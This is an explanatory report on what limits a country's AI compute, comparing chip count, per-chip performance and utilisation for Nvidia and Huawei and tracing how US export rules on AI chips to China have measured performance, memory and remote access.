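# Chip Quality, Chip Quantity and National AI Compute: What Limits a Country, and What Follows for Export Policy

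## What a country's AI compute is and how it is counted

A country's AI compute is its capacity to do the calculations that AI requires. It depends on how many AI chips the country has, how well each chip can perform, and how much of that performance its engineers can use. Analysts disagree about which of these limits a country most.

The disagreement matters because the United States restricts the sale of AI chips to China, and each answer leads to a different rule. If a country is limited mainly by how powerful each chip is, the rule should block chips above a set level of performance (a performance threshold) and can allow weaker ones. If total compute is the main limit, enough weaker chips can do the same work, so the rule has to limit the number of chips or their combined computing power (a volume cap). If the main limit is what a country's own factories can produce, controls on memory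 and chipmaking tools may do more than any rule about finished chips. Much of the evidence comes from comparing Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, with Huawei, the largest Chinese designer.

### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which breaks down into billions of multiply-and-add steps that a processor can do in parallel. Engineers count these steps in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. One petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP per second.

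The logic die, a piece of silicon up to about 850 square millimetres, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the numbers and deliver them to the logic very fast. Both usually rest on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and customers buy the whole assembly, called a package. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), shows Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, as one logic die with HBM stacks around it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that memory made up 63% of what the big American designers spent on chip components in late 2025, compared with 13 or 14% for logic dies.

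No single chip can train or serve a large model at a useful pace, so the chips also need a network. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined closely enough, by the fastest links available, to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's current scale-up domain is a rack of 72 chips. In a B300, the chip in that rack, memory delivers 8 terabytes per second to the logic die. The chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second to other chips in the rack and only 0.1 to chips outside it, so bandwidth falls by a factor of about nine at each step.

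### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. For a frontier model, this takes tens of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their adjustments. Inference is running the finished model for users, and it has two stages that place heavy demands on different parts of a chip.

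In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens at once, so speed depends on how fast it can do arithmetic. In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with stored data from the conversation so far, and it does little arithmetic with each number. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data.

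Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, can do 1 petaFLOP/s on one-byte numbers, and its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second. The logic could therefore do 250 operations in the time one number takes to arrive. Writing a token for a single user takes only about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the logic would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users in one batch, so that each weight is used for many users every time it is fetched, but the chip must still fetch each conversation's own stored context.

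### Number, performance and utilisation

The capacity that a country can put to work is a product of three factors:

**usable compute = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a real workload achieves. Because the factors multiply, a country with chips half as strong can make up the loss with twice as many, if utilisation stays the same. Utilisation may fall, however, because as more chips work on one job, they spend more time passing data to each other, and their logic sits idle while it waits. Much of the dispute over weaker chips is about how steeply utilisation falls as chips are added.

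Analysts usually add up chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of the H100's. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 0.88 million H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The average Huawei chip therefore counts as 0.59 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip as 3.9.

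| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6× |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26× |

Huawei trails Nvidia by a wide margin in both number of chips and performance per chip, and the gap in performance is larger. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia at its present quality, it would produce about 15% of Nvidia's total computing power. If it matched Nvidia's quality but made its present number of chips, it would produce 25%. These figures don't show which factor Huawei could change more easily, which depends on memory supply and manufacturing.

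Epoch AI derived both totals from the supply of memory. For Nvidia, it started from industry estimates of the world's HBM output, assumed that Nvidia uses 52% of it in 2026, and calculated how many chips that memory could supply. For Huawei, it estimated the number of chips from the memory each type needs: 750,000 with a slower memory that is not HBM, 430,000 older chips with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, 240,000 with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, though, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

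These are figures for one year's production. A country's installed stock is what its companies bought or made in earlier years and still run, and the two can differ widely while the industry grows this fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is larger than everything the main designers had sold until then. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, past generations of chips stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years, so an export licence granted in one year adds to the buyer's usable stock for several more.

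China's compute also includes chips that Huawei doesn't produce, such as those from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies imported legally or smuggled in. If a Chinese company rents chips in another country, a count of chips in China would miss the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

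### What counts as one chip

"Chip" can mean a single die or a whole package, and packages hold different numbers of dies. The H100 has one logic die. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, has two large ones with eight stacks of HBM, and Nvidia first presented a later design, Rubin Ultra, with four logic dies. Designers moved to several dies because the machines that print circuits cannot expose a larger area at once. Nvidia has counted chips both ways. In 2025 it announced a rack for its Rubin chips as the NVL144, counting dies, and in 2026 it renamed the system NVL72, counting packages, which halved the number in the name although the rack had not shrunk.

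A designer can also get more chips from a wafer by making the dies smaller. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, Huawei reduced them to about 400 each. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and on a less mature production line losses rise quickly with die size. Smaller dies give Huawei more working chips, each with less silicon. Making more chips and making stronger chips are therefore partly alternative uses of the same wafers, so a chip count is a poor measure of compute unless it is weighted by performance.

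### Number formats

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, which complicates the weighting. A computer can store a number in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values, or in 8 bits (256 values) or 4 bits (16 values). Shorter numbers are less precise but need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives the rule of thumb that speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved. The H100 follows this closely, with 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8.

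Not every chip supports every format. The Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the H100 has none at 4 bits. A chip that lacks a format can still process the shorter numbers, but only at the speed of the next longer format it supports, so the speed gap between two chips changes with the format. The comparison below uses the 910C speed implied by Epoch AI's totals. It takes the B300's 8-bit speed as 2.5 times the H100's, a ratio from Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

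| Chips | Format | Peak speeds in petaFLOP/s | First chip's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and Ascend 910C | 16-bit | 0.99 and about 0.8 | 1.3× |
| H100 and Ascend 910C | 8-bit | 1.98 and about 0.8 | 2.5× |
| H100 and Ascend 950 | 8-bit | 1.98 and 1 | 2× |
| H100 and Ascend 950 | 4-bit | 1.98 and 2 | none |
| B300 and Ascend 950 | 8-bit | about 5 and 1 | 5× |
| B300 and Ascend 950 | 4-bit | 13.5 and 2 | 6.8× |

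The Ascend 950 counts as half an H100 or a whole one, depending on the number format used. Against the B300, it compares worse in the shorter format.

The choice of number format also affects Huawei's total for 2026. The 910C lacks the 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's and counts it as about 0.8 of an H100. The newer 950, scored at 8 bits, counts as 0.5. If the 910C were scored on 8-bit floating-point work too, it would count as about 0.4, and Huawei's total would fall from 0.88 million H100-equivalents to roughly 0.7 million.

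ChinaTalk argues that measuring chips at 8-bit precision understates what new chips can do, because developers now train newer models at 4 bits and inference tolerates the loss of precision. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) warn that popular accounts of Nvidia's progress compare 16-bit speeds of old chips with 4-bit speeds of new ones, which yields nearly double the rate of improvement that the MIT team finds. The team adds that the number of bits can hardly keep shrinking. The 4-bit speed is real capacity for work that tolerates it, but a trend over time has to compare chips at the same precision.

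US export rules adjust for numerical precision by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 scores about 15,800 with both 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) and 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8).

Published peaks may also not be comparable. ChinaTalk gives the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, about 10 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, twice the B300's figure in the table. Mislabeling a 4-bit peak as 8-bit would produce that difference, and so would using a "sparse" peak, a higher figure that holds only when at least half the numbers in a matrix are zeros.

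### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

ChinaTalk describes two imaginary countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, 300,000 of them at the frontier and tightly linked in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, nearly all weaker or older. The newsletter concludes that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models. This conclusion rests on hardware properties and needs testing against actual training runs, but the example shows that the same total can describe very different stocks of chips.

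The clearest omission from this count is memory. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die, so each counts as half an H100. The 950DT has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while the 950PR has only 1.6. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, where low bandwidth matters least. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs, so a large part of Huawei's total is poorly suited to generating answers.

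Including memory bandwidth in the count can also favour Huawei. Counting only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 lead at nearly 200 times in arithmetic but 71 times in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's chips have improved fastest in arithmetic, which is what the unit measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth each took more than three years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 130-fold in a decade and bandwidth about 8-fold.

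Epoch AI has begun to account for memory and communication between chips when it compares their inference performance (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Nexithon Technologies reports the main results, which come from modelled workloads of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks in many steps. On these workloads, a GB300 (the B300 as Nvidia sells it in 72-chip racks) has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Part of the difference comes from the network, since the same silicon does about 1.9 times as much work in groups of 72 as in groups of eight. Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity for such work grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A national stock of H100s and one of GB300s could therefore be equal in H100-equivalents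 but differ tenfold in how many agents they can run.

Software also affects how much work the same hardware does. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that Epoch AI cites, measured a GB300 rack at 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, with each user receiving about 35 tokens per second in both cases. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest.

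## How US export rules have measured chips and limited their numbers

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for sales of the most capable AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, first measured a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Later rules covered speed relative to the size of the silicon, then memory, then total compute. Nvidia designed several chips to fall just under the early limits, and those designs show what each measure missed.

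### Speed and links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting memory. The other was a score of 4,800 for speed multiplied by bit length, a measure BIS renamed total processing performance (TPP) a year later. The limits took effect for China on 21 October 2022, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

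Both limits were very close to the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the limit. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. The H100 far exceeded both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and links that carry 900 gigabytes per second.

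The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one. It slowed the links of the A100 and the H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's full speed on the 16-bit and 8-bit numbers that AI models use. Its TPP was more than three times the limit, and Chinese companies could legally buy as many as Nvidia would sell them. Slower links matter mainly when many chips work on one job, so in practice the rule reduced only the utilisation that a large cluster could reach, not the number of chips or the peak speed of each.

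The same rule also required suppliers to get a licence for a wide range of chips and computers if they knew that the goods would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). The rule therefore limited total compute only within a space of that size.

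BIS restricted chipmaking equipment at the same time, so from the beginning the controls covered both the chips China could buy and those it could make. The equipment restrictions targeted Chinese factories that make logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 or more layers.

### Speed per square millimetre

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips above them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, therefore dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed limit, but the amended text of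 the chip control contains no such limit.

Chinese companies could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by, in the words of BIS, "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". To prevent this, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres.

Suppose a designer split the H100 into four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density would still be about 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a density that high needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600.

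| TPP | Performance density | What an exporter to China needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

These limits apply to data-centre chips. BIS exempted chips for other markets, such as gaming, if their TPP was below 4,800, and allowed more powerful ones with advance notice. It put data-centre chips in the advance-notice group because a buyer with enough resources could still use them to train large AI systems.

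The density test did not limit how many chips a country could buy, but it made compute from unrestricted chips more expensive, because a chip could now avoid the rule only by being slow for its size. A buyer who wanted to make up for weak chips by buying more of them would have to pay for much more silicon, and for the memory, power and networking to go with it.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits this description. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but it does only 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 line, and its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 line, so it needed neither a licence nor advance notice. A buyer would need 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100.

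BIS now measured neither link speed nor memory bandwidth, so Nvidia kept both high in the H20. The chip's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and the speed at which a model writes answers depends on this bandwidth. Nvidia instead cut most of the H20's arithmetic speed, which it had kept in the H800 while reducing link speed.

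The table compares these chips with the H200, a later version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and faster memory. The speeds are Nvidia's published peaks.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links, GB/s | Memory, TB/s | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | no | yes |
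| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | no | no |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | yes | yes |

### Memory and manufacturing

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment, both of which Chinese companies need to make their own chips (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, 2024). The memory control is based on bandwidth density. A stack of HBM needs a licence if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, as every type of HBM then in production did. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that face special licence requirements (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens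 Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

The HBM control covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling H20s in China, each with 96 gigabytes of HBM, while a Korean manufacturer could not sell the same memory to Huawei.

The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed another route, by which a Chinese designer could order chips from a foreign factory and describe them as less capable than they were. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or authorised, or there is evidence that the chip falls outside the limits.

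The US government then restricted the H20, partly because of its memory. On 9 April 2025, it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government did not publish a numerical threshold. Nvidia had designed the H20 around the published limits. It could not easily sell its stock elsewhere, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion.

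The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then the obstacle was Chinese officials, who summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and urged Chinese companies not to buy it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter of the ban, before the letter took effect, but about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

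### Limits on total compute

Earlier limits on chip sales applied to each chip separately, so an exporter could sell any number of chips below the threshold. In its last days, the Biden administration tried a different approach for countries other than China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, left the United States' closest allies largely free to buy and kept the existing bans on China and other adversaries. Most other countries received quotas on total TPP, which buyers could use for fewer strong chips or more weak ones. The basic quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s.

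In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association attacked the "country-by-country quota system" and argued that it would cover mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA (2025)). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*), so the quotas never limited anyone's purchases.

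In January 2026 the US again limited chip volumes, this time for China and as part of a relaxation. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, put this policy into the regulations. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

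The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is about a quarter below both limits. It does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, which the government had banned nine months earlier. AMD's MI325X, the other example BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits, with a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 54,000. That TPP is based on its speed of 13.5 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, because the highest score counts when a chip's score differs between number formats.

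For any chip that qualifies, the rule caps exports to China and Macau at 50% of the company's sales of the same product for use in the United States. The legal text measures both exports and US sales in total TPP, and BIS also describes the cap in terms of shipments. The two measures are equivalent for a single model because every unit has the same TPP. The count of US sales runs from the product's first shipment to the date of the application. A company that had sold a million units of a chip for use in the United States could apply to export up to 500,000.

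Under this formula, a chip made only for China, as the A800 and H800 were, would have a cap of zero because it has no American sales. Each product has its own cap, so a company that sells several qualifying chips in the US can export more in total. Each cap rises with American purchases of that chip, regardless of how much compute China already has, so the rule does not limit China's total compute.

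Exporters have to meet several other conditions:

- The exports must not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The buyer must screen its customers and keep military users from reaching the chips, including over the internet.
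- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and several other countries.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States. A direct shipment to China from another country still faces a presumption of denial. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so the chips pass through American customs on their way to China, and the government collects its share there through a 25% tariff. Trump imposed the tariff the day before the rule took effect.

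Permission did not quickly lead to sales. According to press reports in January 2026, Chinese customs officers had instructions to keep H200s out, and later that month the Chinese government conditionally approved purchases by a few large technology companies. Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips where they could. On 25 February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let any in. Six weeks after the rule took effect, the 50% cap had not yet limited sales, because Chinese restrictions and slow US licensing had kept them far below it.

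### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, and use them over the internet. In October 2023, BIS wrote that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China that held restricted chips. It asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules at the time, but did not restrict remote use directly until three years later.

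The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The same requirement applies to compute for companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. The bureau will review applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

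"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP, or about 220 B300s, which would fill roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train a frontier model. Like the abandoned quotas, it treats a few strong chips the same as many weaker ones with equal total arithmetic performance, and it leaves out memory bandwidth.

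The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked data centres that share resources and balance work. A Chinese company therefore cannot get around the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of thirty sites and linking them for one training run. If the sites stayed separate, each could remain under the threshold. The company could then run a copy of a finished model at each site, though this arrangement would be of little use for training a frontier model.

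An operator that bought its data centre's chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later wants to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Operators that were already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster say some of the agency's assertions about the legal status of those earlier arrangements are contestable.

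To make diversion harder, BIS also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It narrowed the ways factories can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted. The same rule formally removed most of the diffusion framework from the regulations, eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it.

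## The case that chip quality decides

On this view, whether a country can build the most powerful AI models depends on its best chips, and a large stock of weaker ones cannot take their place. A company can divide strong chips among many small jobs with little loss, but many weak chips working on one large job lose time exchanging data. So if two countries have equal total compute, the one with stronger chips can do nearly everything the other can, and can also run larger single jobs.

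The fullest statement of the view is Aqib Zakaria's 2026 essay for ChinaTalk. It responds to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had asked on a podcast why China couldn't simply put "4x, 10x, as many chips together" and said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips. Zakaria replies that these are mostly the wrong kind, such as the controllers in cars and washing machines, and estimates that a country would need more than two billion car controllers to match the arithmetic of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. The B200 speed used in that estimate is probably twice the true one, but even a billion controllers would be absurd. The serious question is whether weaker AI chips can replace stronger ones.

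### Two countries with equal totals on paper

ChinaTalk's two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, each have 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidiana has 300,000 frontier chips (Blackwells and the newer Rubins) in a handful of purpose-built data centres. It also has 600,000 H100s and H800s for large-scale training and demanding inference, and 650,000 older or general-purpose chips for lighter work.

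Huaweiopolis has only about 50,000 frontier chips, spread across several clusters. Its middle tier is 450,000 chips, made up of Huawei Ascend 910Bs and chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, such as the H100. The remaining 6.5 million or so are weaker still and include H20s and general-purpose hardware adapted for AI.

The essay doesn't give the weights behind its totals, but published chip speeds allow a rough check. In the table below, a frontier chip counts as 3.9 H100s, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the average for Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidiana's older chips count as A100s, and the weakest chips in Huaweiopolis count as H20s. The middle tier of Huaweiopolis is half H100s and half 910Bs, which are a third as fast as an H100 according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

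| Country and tier | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidiana, frontier | 300,000 | 3.9 | 1.17 million |
| Nvidiana, H100 and H800 | 600,000 | 1 | 0.60 million |
| Nvidiana, older | 650,000 | 0.32 | 0.21 million |
| **Nvidiana, all** | **1.55 million** | | **1.98 million** |
| Huaweiopolis, frontier | 50,000 | 3.9 | 0.20 million |
| Huaweiopolis, middle | 450,000 | 0.67 | 0.30 million |
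| Huaweiopolis, weakest | 6.5 million | 0.15 | 0.97 million |
| **Huaweiopolis, all** | **7 million** | | **1.47 million** |

Nvidiana totals almost exactly 2 million, but Huaweiopolis falls about a quarter short and would need about 10 million chips in its weakest tier to reach 2 million. The result depends on the type of frontier chip. If the frontier chips are all Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100s each, the totals are nearly equal, at 1.56 million and 1.40 million, but both are well below 2 million.

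So the example probably gives Nvidiana more total compute as well as better chips. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a Huaweiopolis with a true 2 million would have even more weak chips to coordinate.

### Formats, memory and networks

ChinaTalk gives three reasons why Huaweiopolis would still fall behind. One is that Blackwell chips are faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit numbers, and the totals count only 8-bit arithmetic. If every frontier chip is a B300, Nvidiana's lead in arithmetic grows from 1.1 times at 8 bits to 1.8 times at 4 bits. But Chinese designers can also add 4-bit support, as Huawei did in the Ascend 950.

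The essay's argument about memory bandwidth is weaker. A Blackwell's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second and a Rubin's more than 22, while the Ascend 910C's foreign-made memory delivers 3.2. ChinaTalk concludes that much of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic capacity would be useless for inference, because the chips' logic would be idle until data arrived from memory.

But its own example chip, the H20, has slow logic and fast memory. At 4 terabytes per second each, 6.5 million H20s would deliver 26 million terabytes per second. All of Nvidiana's chips together would deliver about 10 million, even if every frontier chip were a Rubin. Nvidiana has more bandwidth per chip, but this matters mainly when a model is too large or too slow to run on one chip and has to be split across several. The memory argument therefore depends largely on how well the chips are linked.

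ChinaTalk's last reason is that the network between chips is much slower than memory. Weaker chips use the network more often because each handles a smaller part of the job. As a company adds chips, each one contributes less, and eventually adding more brings no gain.

ChinaTalk adds that in extreme cases training can fail because updates to the model arrive late. This can happen if chips continue without waiting for one another. In the usual method they all wait, so a slow network delays training but does not harm the result.

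How much time the chips lose also depends on how the network is built. One reader replied to ChinaTalk that Huawei joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in a single scale-up domain, while Nvidia joins 72 chips.

The thought experiment also assumes that Nvidiana's best chips are together and Huaweiopolis's are scattered, which has little to do with chip quality. ChinaTalk describes Nvidiana's training runs as using tens of thousands of chips at once. Huaweiopolis has 50,000 frontier chips, so it could train on that scale too if it moved them to one site. Nvidiana could still run a job six times as large on its frontier chips, and this is the part of its advantage that comes from the chips themselves.

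ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American lab does, which is hard while they compete with each other. A government could address that obstacle without making a better chip.

Measurements of real systems support the view better than the thought experiment does. In 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how many AI agents different systems could run at once. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system handled up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. Per chip, the GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. The 20-fold figure is the best case, and a comparison per megawatt matters less to a country with plenty of electricity. Still, the H200, which the United States agreed to sell to China, is much further behind on this test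 than its arithmetic speed suggests.

### Guard the best chips, or sell the older ones

People who think the best chips decide the outcome have drawn opposite conclusions about exports. Some want the government to guard those chips above all. ChinaTalk writes that "we should be building enforcement around these crown jewels" and not only around total compute. It sees the SCALE Act, a bill in Congress that would tie the export limit to the best chips China can make at scale, as a step in that direction.

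Others conclude that the United States can sell older chips as long as it keeps the best ones. This resembles American policy before 2022. Phillips-Robins and Tan recount in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) that officials then generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration abandoned that approach, and its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim was now to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

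The Trump administration returned to the older approach in July 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would get "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", but the "fourth best", as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). He wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In the same interview, quoted by Quartz, he said the United States should "keep one step ahead of what they can build".

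Officials defended selling the H200 to China in similar terms that December. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the plan would keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art and "hooked" on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, called the H200 a "lagging" technology, according to Commersant's *China to limit access to Nvidia’s H200 chips despite Trump export approval*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

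This remained the administration's position in November 2026. After the government restricted remote access to advanced chips, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026).

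### How far behind is an older chip?

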